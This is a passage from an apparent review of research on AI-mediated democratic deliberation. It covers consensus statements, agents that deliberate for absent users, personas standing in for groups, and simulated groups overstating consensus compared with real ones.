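Endorsing a statement also differs from accepting a decision. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that persists. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), critics of the system object that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues defend combining people's rankings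 rather than the strengths of their preferences, partly because people could exaggerate how strongly they feel. They also describe fairness and access to trustworthy information as continuing challenges.

In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), AI agents deliberate for absent users by writing opinions, proposing statements and ranking them. Two AI judges rated the winning statements the most representative among those produced by ten methods, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Part of the agreement therefore seems to come from vagueness, and vague statements are little help to a model that has to answer either A or C.

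### Can personas stand in for groups?

The personas in Learning to Negotiate are single, absolute instructions. Some express values that real groups hold, such as following tradition, but one requires an element of chaos in every plan. None of them specifies a second choice or how much worse a concession would be, which is the information that shows B is a good compromise in the running example. The personas may still help models practise combining competing demands, but an agreement between them is not evidence that people with those values would accept it.

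More detailed personas are not reliably accurate either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll, in which people gave their opinions before and after discussion. Agents built from the records of real respondents failed to match the first-round opinions and gave less weight to arguments from their peers.

Simulated groups can also reach consensus more often than real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each participant with an agent that started from that person's answer. Full consensus was about 34 or 44 percentage points more common among the agents than among the people, depending on the model's mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost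 always did, but the gap remained after Shao matched participation. A logic puzzle has a right answer, so the gap may be larger or smaller in conflicts of values.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose judging an agent by whether the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would reach with the person taking part, measured by what each participant expects to gain. This is a better standard than whether the agent sounds like the person. They fine-tuned models on data from consensus-finding sessions and concluded that it is feasible to train agents to represent individual participants. By their standard, a small error in an agent's opinion does no harm if the group's decision stays the same, but a similar error would matter a great deal if it concerned the point that decides a close vote.

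On Habermolt, agents wrote more varied opinions when they first interviewed their users about the topic. Those opinions had an average similarity of 0.649, compared with 0.745 for opinions written from stored profiles, though the lower figure is based on only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, and longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the opinions came partly from the underlying model rather than from the users. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion.
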